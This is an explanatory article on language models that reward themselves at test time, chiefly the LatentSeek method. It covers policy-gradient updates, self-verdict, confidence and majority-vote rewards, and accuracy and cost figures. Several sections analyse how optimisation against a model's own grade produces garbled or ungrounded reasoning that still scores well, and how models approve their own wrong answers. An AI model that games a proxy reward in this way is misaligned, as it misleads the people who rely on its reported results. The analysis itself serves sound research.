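# Language models that reward themselves at test time, and how their outputs become incoherent or ungrounded

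## What does it mean for a language model to reward itself while it answers?

A language model continues text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers train it on a large body of text and then leave its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged, so the same network handles every question. Test-time optimisation instead adjusts something inside the model for each question, after ordinary training has ended, to try to improve the answer.

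A self-reward is a score that a language model computes for its own output, with no label or outside judge. Methods that make adjustments while a model answers need a score for each attempt to choose the direction of the adjustment, and most questions worth asking have no answer key to provide one. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores instead of worked examples, and it means just a number. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) argues that direct human supervision cannot keep pace with the volume and complexity of what models now generate, which is the main appeal of self-rewards. However, a self-reward can rise while the answer gets worse or the text around it becomes incoherent.

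### One question, step by step

In an invented example, a baker has 3 trays of 4 rolls and sells 5 rolls. How many are left? The right answer is 7.

Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, in which each position can use information from the positions before it. A hidden state is the vector for one position at one layer. The output layer, which papers call the LM head, uses the final hidden state at the current position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

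Suppose the model has written "3 × 4 =" and only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: 5 for "12", 3 for "7" and 2 for "14". The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The program then either takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random with those probabilities (sampling). It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. When the model writes out its steps before the answer ("3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7"), the text is called a chain of thought, or CoT. Plain CoT, with no optimisation, is the usual baseline in this field.

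The final hidden state affects the rest of the text only through the token that the program picks from it. A small change to this vector immediately changes the token probabilities, but nothing in the change makes the new token fit the words on either side.

### How a score becomes a change

Now suppose the model has reached "the number left is", with 60% on "7" and 40% on "17" (it may add the 5 instead of subtracting it). Something scores the finished answer. Picking a token is a jump from one word to another, so there is no smooth slope to follow from the score back through the choice. A policy gradient gets round this. The program samples an output, looks up its reward, and nudges whatever it is allowed to change so that this output becomes more likely in proportion to the reward, or less likely if the reward is negative. In symbols:

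$$\nabla_{\phi} J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\phi}(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\,R(q,y)\,\nabla_{\phi}\log \pi_{\phi}(y \mid q)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is a sampled answer, $\pi_\phi(y \mid q)$ is the model's probability of giving that answer, and $R$ is the reward. $\phi$ is the adjustable part of the model, which may be weights, hidden states or something else. The last factor is the direction of change in $\phi$ that makes $y$ more probable, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over samples. Yang and colleagues' version measures the reward relative to a baseline, so the update makes an answer more probable only if it scores better than a typical attempt.

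In the baker example, let $\phi$ be the two output scores. If the program samples "7", gives it a reward of 1 and takes one step of size 0.5, the probability of "7" rises from 60% to about 69%. If it instead samples "17" and gives that a reward of 1, the same rule and step size lower the probability of "7" from 60% to about 45%. Whether an answer is true affects the update only through $R$, so the result depends on where $R$ comes from.

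### What a method can adjust

Published methods differ in what they use as $\phi$. There are five main options, ordered roughly from the end of the model backwards, with the weights last.

- Output scores. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, describe EM-INF, which adjusts the scores at each token so that the probabilities concentrate on fewer candidates.
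- Hidden states just before the output layer. LatentSeek, the method that Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduced, changes these for the opening stretch of an answer and lets the model write the rest normally. *SLOT* (2025) instead adds one small vector to all of them, and fits that vector to the wording of the prompt, so it involves no self-reward.
- States in a middle layer. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, insert extra vectors partway up the stack, between the prompt and the answer, where every later token can draw on them directly.
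- Vectors added to the input. LTPO, from Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, appends placeholder vectors to the prompt and tunes those.
- The weights. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, run reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves and change the network.

Changes to output scores, hidden states, middle-layer states and input vectors last for only one question. The weights stay frozen, and the program discards whatever it tuned, so the next question starts with the original model. Changes to the weights persist unless someone restores a saved copy. Zuo and colleagues found that a model they had adapted on one test set also did better on others, but harmful changes could carry over too. "Test time" is also a loose label for their method, because they train for 80 episodes on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, before measuring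 the result.

The hidden-state work so far covers a narrow range of questions and models. Li and colleagues tested open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics questions, and Ye and colleagues did the same with models of 3 to 14 billion. Yu and colleagues also used graduate-level science questions, on models in the same range.

### Where the reward comes from

When a question has a labelled answer, a program reads the final number off the text, compares it with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward is wrong only if the key is wrong or the program misreads the answer. A trained reward model is less exact. It is usually a separate network that has learned from human preferences which outputs people rate highly, and its developers then freeze it. Its standard still comes from outside the model that is answering, but Yang and colleagues point out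 that its scores remain proxies for what people wanted, and optimisation can exploit the difference.

A self-reward gives up that outside standard. There are three kinds.

To compute the verdict reward, the program gives the model the baker question and the model's own answer, "7", asks it to judge whether the answer is right, and converts the reply into a number, which in LatentSeek ranges from −1 to 0. Li and colleagues also tested a perfect checker to see how well the method could work with a flawless judge. This checker compares the model's answer with the correct one and returns 0 if they match and −1 otherwise. It is useful only for research, since anyone who already had the correct answer would not need the method.

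The confidence reward is computed directly from how concentrated the next-token probabilities are, without asking the model anything. The common measure is entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. For the three continuations of "3 × 4 =" above, the entropy is about 0.52. It would be 1.10 if the model were evenly split among them, and the reward would be lower. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists five formulas in use. Some use the whole distribution at each step, while others use only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. The two kinds would score an answer differently if it contained an unlikely token sampled from a sharply peaked distribution.

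To compute the agreement reward, the program samples many answers to the same question and treats the most frequent one as correct. If eight attempts at the baker question give "7" five times, "17" twice and "2" once, each "7" gets a reward of 1 and the other three answers get 0. If "17" had come up five times, those answers would have been rewarded instead. *TTRL*, which made this approach well known, samples 64 responses per question for the vote. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

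Confidence and agreement rewards both reward the model for leaning further towards what it already prefers. He and colleagues argue formally that both kinds of reward make the model converge on a sharpened version of its initial distribution. If the model starts out giving "17" a probability of 60%, sharpening raises that probability, which helps if 17 is the right answer.

The verdict reward is harder to classify, and researchers disagree about it. He et al. count self-verification as an external reward because checking a solution can be easier than producing one, so a check may add information that the answer lacked. Yang et al. treat models that train on their own judgments as a boundary case between human standards and no human standards. Both views have some merit. Seeing that 12 − 5 is not 17 is easier than setting up the problem, and a second look can catch a mistake. But if the model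 misunderstood what "sells" implies when it answered, it will misunderstand it again when it grades. Here, the verdict counts as a self-reward because the same network produces both the answer and the grade.

The reward can be chosen independently of what is adjusted. *MILR*, an image generation method, searches through internal vectors with a policy gradient, much as LatentSeek does, but its reward comes from an image quality critic.

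### Where the idea came from

Methods that change a frozen model's internal vectors while it writes predate self-reward. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) wanted to control the topic and mood of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without retraining it. They attached a small outside classifier, either a list of topic words or a single trained layer, to estimate how well the text fitted the wanted topic or mood. At every token, they took 3 to 10 small steps to push the model's stored activations towards a higher estimate. The classifier worked directly on the activations, so they could follow its gradient and did not need a policy gradient.

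They also ran into a problem that later methods would share. They warned that, without constraints, the procedure quickly produces unrealistic text that satisfies the classifier, because the steering moves the model into regions where ordinary language rarely occurs. They added a penalty for drifting from the unmodified model's predictions, mixed the modified and unmodified probabilities before sampling each token, and discarded samples that were too repetitive. The penalty and the mixing keep the output close to what the unmodified model would have written, while discarding samples only reduces repetition.

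*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) developed the self-judging half of the idea, but used it to update the model's weights during training. The model, built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, started from several thousand human-written or human-ranked examples. It wrote four candidate responses to a prompt and graded each out of 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not explicitly for correctness. The researchers trained it to prefer its top-scoring response over its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. Between the first version and the third, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Mathematics and logical reasoning were among the tasks that did not improve.

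In 2025, LatentSeek and LTPO combined the two strands. They kept the frozen weights and adjustable vectors of the 2019 work, replaced the outside classifier with the model's own evaluation or confidence, and ran the loop on one question at a time, mostly in mathematics. This combination did not automatically include the earlier fluency safeguards.

### Three ways for the output to go wrong

Li and colleagues write that the output of their method, LatentSeek, "may be incoherent and semantically ungrounded". Incoherence and ungroundedness are different faults, and a third is easy to confuse with them.

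Incoherent output is text whose words do not form readable sentences. Ungrounded output can be fluent, but its claims or answer have no support in the question, the facts or the steps shown. Empty output is readable text that carries no information about the question. For example, the reply "I have considered this carefully and checked each step, and I am confident in the result" to the baker is empty because it contains no claim about rolls, true or false.

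Optimisation can make a model's text fluent but wrong, or broken but correct. People tend to read fluency as a sign of correctness, and in text from ordinary models, broken sentences usually do mean that something has failed. The four examples below are invented.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | "Three trays of four make 12 rolls. Selling 5 leaves 7." | "Three trays of four make 12 rolls. The 5 sold bring it to 17." |
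| Unreadable | "Let tray, of rollsThe 12 down sell 5 andSo left: 7" | "TheThe tray sell of of 12, with 5 rolls andLet: 17" |

Groundedness is a separate property from those in this table. "The baker has 9 rolls and sells 2, which leaves 7" is readable and ends in the right number, yet no part of the working comes from the question. A benchmark would mark both this answer and the unreadable one that gives 7 correct, because the usual procedure, which Ye and colleagues follow, compares only the final number with the key. A model can therefore achieve high accuracy with text that nobody could follow or check.

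Each type of self-reward can miss problems in the text. An agreement reward compares only the extracted answers, so the text before them does not affect it. A confidence reward depends on how predictable the tokens are, so stock phrases can score well. Only the verdict reward assesses the whole text, but the judge is the same model whose altered hidden states produced it. Li and colleagues caution that changing too many hidden states can make the reward unreliable, especially when the resulting words no longer make sense.

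## How does LatentSeek use the model's own verdict to change its hidden states?

If the model's grade for its own answer is too low, LatentSeek changes the hidden states behind the opening words and has the model write the rest again. Li and colleagues allow up to ten of these updates per question.

### From one answer to the next

1. The model writes a CoT answer with greedy decoding. The program stores the hidden state from which the output layer produced each token.
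2. The model grades the complete answer. If the grade is above a threshold, the program stops and returns the plain CoT answer.
3. Otherwise the program keeps the stored states for the first 5% to 30% of the tokens, depending on the model and the benchmark, and discards the rest.
4. It shifts each of the kept states with a policy-gradient step, using the grade as the reward.
5. The output layer turns each shifted state into its most likely token. Together these tokens form a new opening.
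6. The model reads the question and the new opening, continues normally to a final answer, and grades that answer. The program then stops or returns to step 4.

If an answer has 150 tokens and the program keeps 20% of them, it adjusts 30 hidden states. Each state in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 numbers, so the program adjusts about 123,000 numbers in total.

Changing the opening works well because the rest of the answer depends on it. When Li and colleagues changed hidden states starting 40% of the way through the answer, average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was lower by 5 points in one answer format and 10 in the other. Changing more of the answer did not help either. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did best when they changed the states of 20% of the tokens and worst at 80%, while the accuracy of the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, barely changed with the percentage.

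The published algorithm returns the answer from the last round, even if an earlier answer got a higher grade. Ye and colleagues found that their own method, LTPO, worked better when it kept the vectors with the highest reward rather than the final ones.

### The update

Let $q$ be the question, $y$ the whole answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ the hidden states that the program may change. The aim is to find the states with the highest expected reward:

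$$z^* = \arg\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z, q)}\big[R(q,y)\big]$$

The probability of an answer has two parts, one for the decoded opening and one for the normal continuation:

$$\pi(y \mid z, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(y_t \mid z_t)\; \prod_{t=N+1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

In the opening, each token depends only on its own hidden state. After position $N$, each token depends on the question and all the text so far, as in any language model. The policy gradient needs the derivative of the logarithm of this product. The continuation contains no $z$ once the opening tokens are fixed, so it drops out, and each $z_t$ appears in exactly one of the remaining factors. That leaves a separate update for each position, with step size $\eta$:

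$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,y)\,\nabla_{z_t} \log \pi(y_t \mid z_t)\big]$$

The continuation still matters because the model grades the complete answer, so $R$ depends on all of it. But every position in the opening receives the same $R$. If the twelfth word sent the solution in the wrong direction, the update also pushes against the first eleven.

The formula averages over sampled answers, but Li and colleagues use greedy decoding, which gives a single answer per round. They found that it worked better than random sampling, averaging 64.6% against 60.9% in one of the two answer formats on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems.

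The reward ranges from −1 to 0, so an update can only make the current tokens less likely. Suppose an answer begins with "To", which had a probability of 60%, the only alternative was "First", at 40%, and the answer gets the lowest reward, −1. For simplicity, suppose also that the program adjusts the two output scores directly, with a step size of 0.5. One update lowers "To" to 50.1%, and greedy decoding still picks it. A second update with the same reward lowers "To" to 38%, and greedy decoding picks "First" instead. "First" is chosen because it was the next most likely word, and there is no evidence that it is a better start until the model has written and graded a new answer.

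In this example, a milder reward of −0.17 would lower "To" only to 58%. LatentSeek's real updates are less sensitive to the size of the reward because they use Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Adam's first step is about equally large whether the reward is −0.17 or −1, so at that point the grade mainly determines whether an update happens.

### Why each position moves on its own

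Normally, each new word affects the hidden states that come after it. LatentSeek takes the hidden states for the opening from the first CoT answer and from then on treats them as independent vectors, so a new word at position 7 doesn't affect the state at position 8.

The output layer computes the token probabilities at each position from the hidden state at that position alone, so the tokens are exactly independent given their states. Treating the states themselves as independent is a simplification, but it greatly reduces computation. The program can decode the whole opening at once, and it has to compute gradients only through the output layer instead of the full stack of layers.

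Yu and colleagues point out that, under this simplification, each state changes only through the probability of its own token, so the update doesn't directly account for how that state affects later reasoning. Partly for this reason, their method, GradCuit, inserts its vectors in a middle layer. Changing states independently can also leave neighbouring words that no longer fit together, and the openings LatentSeek produces are often broken English.

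Li and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that independence need not be a serious limit. They compare LatentSeek to a multi-prover interactive proof, a concept from computer science in which a verifier with limited computing time questions several provers, who have unlimited computing power but may lie. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questioning starts. If the claim being checked is true, some set of provers must be able to convince the verifier with a probability of at least two-thirds, and if it is false, no set of provers may do so with a probability above one-third.

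In the comparison, each adjusted token is a prover that can send one very short message. The first CoT answer corresponds to the provers' meeting before the questioning, since it gives all the tokens a common starting point. The model's continuation of the text is part of the verifier. Li and colleagues show that provers limited to short messages are collectively as powerful as ordinary ones, because a long message can be split among many provers. A 1990 theorem by Babai, Fortnow and Lund then implies that such a system can handle every problem in NEXP, a very large class that includes all of NP.

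Li and colleagues put this argument in an appendix because they consider it a "heuristic guideline" and not a rigorous validation. It ignores the gradient updates, so it does not guarantee that the program can reach every token it might need. The theorem also concerns only whether convincing provers exist, while LatentSeek has to find them within ten updates. And it assumes that false claims rarely fool the verifier, which nobody has established for a language model that grades its own work. Li and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they say their conclusion depends on a strong base model and a well-aligned reward.

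### What the model grades

The grade combines four verdicts. For each, the program shows the model the question and its answer and tells it to reply "True" or "False".

| Check | What the model has to decide | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Is the final answer correct? The prompt forbids analysing the steps. | 1 |
| Understanding | Does the solution interpret the problem correctly and address all of it? | 1 |
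| Calculation | Does each calculation give the same result when the model redoes it? | 2 |
| Completeness | Does the solution end with a definite answer and not, say, an unfinished formula? | 2 |

The prompts come from *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025), which proposes "aspect verifiers" that each approve or reject one aspect of an answer. Those verifiers can be different models with different training, but in LatentSeek the model that wrote the answer performs all four checks.

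The program adds up the weights and scales the result to between −1 and 0. The weights total 6, so each failed check lowers the score by its weight divided by 6. An answer that passes every check scores 0. An answer that fails only the calculation check, or only the completeness check, scores −2/6, or about −0.33. One that fails only the final-answer check scores −1/6, or about −0.17.

The reward gives twice as much weight to giving a definite answer as to giving a correct one, which is strange for a reward that is supposed to favour correct answers. When Li and colleagues measured how often the reward agreed with the answer key, they counted any reward above −0.2 as positive. An answer that passes the other checks therefore counts as positive even if the model has just judged its final result to be wrong. If the program used the same threshold to decide when to stop, it would return that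 answer without further changes.

The weights also favour some kinds of ungrounded text. The invented solution from earlier, "The baker has 9 rolls and sells 2, which leaves 7," is complete and has correct arithmetic and the right final answer. Only the understanding check can catch the made-up numbers, and if it does, the reward is −0.17, which still counts as positive. None of the four prompts covers readability.

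In the wrong solution, "Three trays of four make 12 rolls. The 5 sold bring it to 17", the arithmetic is correct and the answer is definite, so the reward depends on how well the model rereads the question. If the model notices both that it misread "sells" and that 17 is wrong, the reward is −0.33 and counts as negative. If it notices only one of these, the reward is −0.17. If it repeats the misreading in both checks, the answer gets a perfect reward of 0.

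The weights varied between experiments. On MATH-500 in the boxed-answer format, they were 1:1:1:2 for Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which halves the weight of the calculation check. For several models in this format, Li and colleagues also added a reward for following the requested layout, with a weight of 2 or 3. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, layout had a weight of 3, three times that of a correct final answer. If they scaled the total in the same way, failing only the final-answer check would lower the reward by about 0.11 in that experiment. They also adjusted the learning rate and the share of tokens for some models, benchmarks and formats. Most learning rates were 0.03 or 0.05, but the rate was 10 for Qwen2.5-1.5B in two of the JSON experiments.

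### How much accuracy improved

The main comparison covers five open models: Qwen2-7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was asked to answer every question in two formats, one with the final answer in a LaTeX box and the other in JSON, a structured text format, with separate fields for the thought process and the final answer. The figures below are percentage accuracies averaged over the five models.

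| Benchmark | Format | CoT | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Boxed | 73.4 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | JSON | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500 | Boxed | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500 | JSON | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Boxed | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024 | JSON | 0.7 | 7.3 |

LatentSeek improved the average in all six rows, but the gains varied widely across models. On GSM8K in the boxed format, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50% to 79% and Qwen2-7B from 68% to 84%. Those two models account for about nine-tenths of the average gain. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 92.0% to 92.5%, or 6 more correct answers out of 1,319. Li and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's training included data in the boxed style, which gave it high scores before any optimisation.

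Some of LatentSeek's largest gains came where the answer format had hurt the baseline. With plain CoT, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 68% of GSM8K when it had to box its answer, but only 15% when it had to write JSON. LatentSeek raised the JSON figure to 44%, still less than plain CoT scored with boxed answers. Qwen2.5-7B also did better with plain boxed CoT (88%) than with LatentSeek in JSON (85%).

The paper's examples suggest one way this could happen. In one question, Lloyd's chickens lay 252 eggs a day, he sells them at $2 a dozen, and the task is to find his weekly earnings. The plain JSON answer describes the last multiplication without doing it, then gives $5,880. LatentSeek's answer writes out 147 × 2 and reaches the correct $294. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in JSON, LatentSeek's answers were also 3.8 times as long as the CoT answers, while in nearly all other cases the lengths were similar. So for this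 model, at least part of the gain may come from getting it to write out its working, which CoT is already meant to do.

The AIME 2024 set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points for a single model. Across all five models, the boxed average rose from 4.0% to 10.0%, or from 6 to 15 correct answers out of 150 attempts. In JSON, the count rose from 1 to 11. No model did worse in either format, but a handful of lucky answers would change the percentages noticeably.

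These runs also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which is very little for competition mathematics. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit for a newer model, Qwen3-14B, from 4,096 tokens to 64,000, its plain CoT average on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 10% to 75%. The low baselines in the table are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do with a higher limit. Li and colleagues also tested a stronger small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, separately on AIME 2024. LatentSeek raised its score from 63% to 73% in the boxed format, or 3 more problems, and from 40% to 57% in JSON, or 5 more.

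All of these figures come from LatentSeek's developers. Reruns by Ye and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues generally found smaller gains, and in some settings losses.

### How often it intervenes, and at what cost

LatentSeek leaves many answers unchanged. Averaged over the five models, it made 0.7 updates per question on GSM8K in the boxed format and 1.5 in JSON, and 1.6 and 1.2 on MATH-500. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the search converges quickly. The loop does stop soon, but it stops when the model accepts its own answer, which may still be wrong.

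On GSM8K in the boxed format, LatentSeek averaged 0.05 updates per question with Qwen2.5-14B, so at most about 5% of the answers can have received any update. But 8% of the model's CoT answers were wrong. Some of those wrong answers must have passed the model's first grading, so LatentSeek never tried to fix them.

The problem was far worse for Mistral-7B, a sixth model excluded from the five-model averages. It averaged 0.08 updates in the same setting, although only 23% of its CoT answers were correct, so it must have approved wrong first answers to at least two-thirds of the questions. LatentSeek raised its accuracy by less than 1 point. A weak model that rarely rejects its own answers can therefore make the method look efficient.

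Few updates do not make the method fast, either. Ye and colleagues timed LatentSeek on Llama-3.1-8B, with the usual limit of ten updates:

| Benchmark | CoT, seconds per problem | LatentSeek, seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 49–62 |
| AIME 2024 | 63 | 872–1,002 |

LatentSeek took roughly 8 to 11 times as long as CoT on GSM8K and 14 to 16 times as long on AIME, depending on which of the two answer formats it used. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model having to generate a full text at every update. The gradient step takes little compute because it involves only the output layer, and Li and colleagues ran each experiment on a single GPU.

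Grading probably accounts for much of the time. In Li and colleagues' boxed GSM8K runs, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.7 updates per question. The program grades the first answer and each revision with four prompts, so a question takes about 11 grading replies on average. Some of these can be long, because the calculation check tells the model to redo the arithmetic step by step. In the JSON format, Li and colleagues counted slightly fewer tokens for LatentSeek than for best-of-N with three samples, a baseline that keeps the answer with the highest self-reward. Questions on which the model keeps rejecting its answers take the most computation, with ten updates requiring ten new continuations and 44 grading replies.

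## Why does the optimised text become incoherent, and is it still reasoning?

Li and colleagues warn of incoherent and ungrounded output in the caption of their first figure, and their examples show it. One GSM8K question concerns two trains that each travel 80 miles west on one day and 150 miles north on the next. The plain CoT answer is 197.5 miles. LatentSeek's answer begins "Let find this, let'll more understand it down step two andLet" and ends with 230, which is correct. Another question asks for a program's total downloads over three months, and CoT gets 213. LatentSeek's answer opens with "First solve the total downloads of downloads", then adds 60 + 180 + 126 to get 366, which is also correct.

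Both openings are incoherent, but the downloads answer is grounded because its three numbers follow from the question. The trains answer is more doubtful because its closing sentence derives 230 from the fact that both trains travel the same distance in each direction, and 230 does not follow from that. The paper omits the middle of the answer, which may add 80 and 150.

Li and colleagues print seven such cases, all ones where CoT was wrong and LatentSeek was right. They don't report how often incoherent text ends in a wrong answer. The printed baselines may also be unreliable, because the same CoT answer, 197.5, appears for the trains question and for an unrelated question about how many television episodes someone watched, which looks like a copying error.

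### How one word replaces another

The broken wording follows almost directly from the update rule. Li and colleagues do not give the derivation below, but it uses only their published update and the definition of the softmax.

Every token $j$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_j$, and the output layer computes the token's score as the product $w_j \cdot z$, where $z$ is the hidden state. If $a$ is the token currently at that position and $p_j$ are the current probabilities, then

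$$\nabla_z \log \pi(a \mid z) = w_a - \sum_j p_j w_j$$

This is the current token's output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all output vectors. Because LatentSeek's rewards are never positive, an update can only move the state away from the current token and towards that average.

In a hypothetical example, the tokens "To", "Let" and "First" have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and their output vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The reward is −0.5 each time and the step size is 1.

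| | "To" | "Let" | "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 (57%) | 1.50 (35%) | 0.00 (8%) |
| After one update | 1.79 (48%) | 1.67 (43%) | 0.04 (8%) |
| After two updates | 1.53 (37%) | 1.89 (54%) | 0.08 (9%) |

The score that "To" loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so nearly all goes to the runner-up. After two updates, greedy decoding picks "Let". If the model rejects that answer too, the next update lowers the score of "Let", and "To" returns to the top with 1.72 against 1.66. Li and colleagues plotted how individual hidden states moved during optimisation and found that some zigzagged, while others moved steadily in one direction or turned back once. This arithmetic would produce zigzags, although the Adam optimiser damps them by carrying over part of each earlier step.

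Because real output vectors are not orthogonal, lowering the current token's score also lowers the scores of tokens with similar vectors. The replacement may therefore be less similar to the current token than the runner-up is.

### Neighbouring words switch separately

Suppose the model gives "solve" a 60% probability of following "To", and "find" 35%. Both "To solve" and "To find" are good openings. After "Let", the model would normally continue with "'s", say with 95% probability, and almost never with "find". But LatentSeek computed the second hidden state when the first word was still "To", and does not recompute it. When both positions switch to their second most likely words, the result is "Let find".

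The trains answer does begin with "Let find", and much of the rest fits the same pattern. Its CoT version opens "To solve this problem, we need to break it down into steps." Lining up the two texts word by word gives these pairs, among others:

| CoT word | LatentSeek word | Where the new word would have fitted |
|---|---|---|
| To | Let | "Let's …" |
| solve | find | "To find …" |
| need | 'll | "To solve this problem, we'll …" |
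| break | understand | "we need to understand …" |
| into | step | "break it down step by step" |
| steps | two | "break it down into two parts" |

The alignment is an inference from the printed texts, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. Almost every new word would have made sense after the old words, but few make sense after the other new words. The same answer later contains the fragment "80ward". The question says that the trains travel "westward", which a tokeniser may well split into "west" and "ward", so "80" probably replaced "west" and left "ward" in place. The same kind of replacement could explain "theella" and "thecy", two strings that Li and colleagues found among the first three tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. They could be "the" followed by the ends of names such as Stella and Tracy.

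The states are deliberately independent of one another, which makes the sentences incoherent. Li and colleagues argue that if each state depended on the words before it, the optimisation would concentrate on the first token, because everything else follows from it. Independent states let the program explore many more openings, although most of these are not English.

### Why the reward lets broken text through

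The grading prompts do not cover readability, and two of them ignore most of the text. The final-answer check skips the steps, and the calculation check covers only the arithmetic expressions. One example of a solution that passes the completeness check is just the line "final answer: 8." The understanding check comes closest to detecting a garbled opening, because the model has to follow a solution to decide whether it interprets the problem correctly, but the prompt describes misread questions and does not mention broken sentences.

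The objective also has no penalty for straying from ordinary text, like the one Dathathri and colleagues added in 2019. If a fluent opening and a garbled one both lead to accepted answers, LatentSeek returns whichever comes first.

Li and colleagues caution that broken text may also make the model's verdicts less reliable. This is the main danger of the loop, because a bad verdict either stops the search on a wrong answer or triggers another update, which can make the text harder to judge.

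### What happens when more of the text changes, or a later part

Accuracy usually falls as LatentSeek optimises a larger share of the answer. Li and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 80% on six models. Qwen2-7B got steadily worse over the whole range. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B declined gradually beyond 20%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped sharply. Only Qwen2.5-14B did best at a large share, around 60%, and its accuracy stayed above 91% throughout.

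Li and colleagues describe the largest model as highly stable, but it accepted nearly all of its first answers on GSM8K, so how much text the program would have changed made little difference. Mistral-7B, whose curve is also fairly flat, rarely rejected an answer either. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most sensitive model, averaged 4.6 updates per question in JSON. The curves may therefore partly reflect how often each model rejects its own answers, and they provide little evidence about whether a large model could tolerate a long broken opening.

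Adjusting a larger share of the states could hurt for at least two reasons. The judge has more damaged text to read, as Li and colleagues suggest. The model also has less text left in which to repair the damage, because it writes normally only after the last adjusted position. With 80% of the states adjusted, much of the working may already be in the damaged part.

The experiment on middle tokens partly separates the effect of where the changes are made from the effect of how many there are. Starting the changes 40% of the way through the answer preserved about half of LatentSeek's improvement over CoT on GSM8K in the boxed format and about a third in JSON. Li and colleagues explain the smaller improvement by saying that the untouched opening cannot use the improved states that follow it.

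A simpler explanation is that the opening may already contain the mistake. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests this on Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems. The researchers cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut, without adding any text. In the attempts the paper shows, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but at some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low for all later cuts. If LatentSeek starts its changes after that point, it is modifying a solution that has already gone wrong.

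### Do the broken words do the reasoning?

Li and colleagues conclude from their examples that the best reasoning paths for language models differ fundamentally from human ones, and that hidden states may be a more natural place to search for them. They also argue that wrong answers can lie close to right ones in hidden-state space, since small adjustments turned one into the other.

The rival, more ordinary explanation is that disturbing the opening gives the model another attempt at the question. Greedy decoding produces only one answer, but after a disturbed opening the model writes a different continuation, in mostly normal English, which is sometimes better. On this view, the broken words are a side effect of the disturbance, and the reasoning happens after them.

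The printed examples fit the rival account at least as well. In a question about three people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, LatentSeek's opening is garbled, but sound working follows, adding 80, 60 and 100 to get 240 and dividing by 3. The closeness argument is also weaker than it looks. The program moved only the states behind the opening words, and the model recomputed all later states after those words changed. A small movement that changes one word can lead to a completely different solution, so the distance moved is a poor measure of how close the two solutions were.

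Independent evidence suggests that models can still reach the right answer after nonsense interrupts their working. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 mathematics problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved and interrupted each model's working at five points. In one condition, they inserted random characters until these made up a third of the current step, which left it unreadable. In another, they replaced the step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then resumed eight times. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem.

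This only partly supports the rival account. The models could already solve all of the problems, so the experiment shows recovery, not improvement. Recovery was weaker when the disturbance came early, and LatentSeek always disturbs the beginning. These models were also trained in long reasoning and had habits such as writing "wait" and rechecking. Noise could more than triple the length of their working, whereas LatentSeek's answers were at most 10% longer than CoT answers in nearly all settings. If the models in LatentSeek recover, they do so with less extra text.

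Disrupting a chain of thought also seems more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, although the new answer may be wrong too. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a chain of thought is cut partway and the rest is regenerated, the original answer reappears more often if it was correct.

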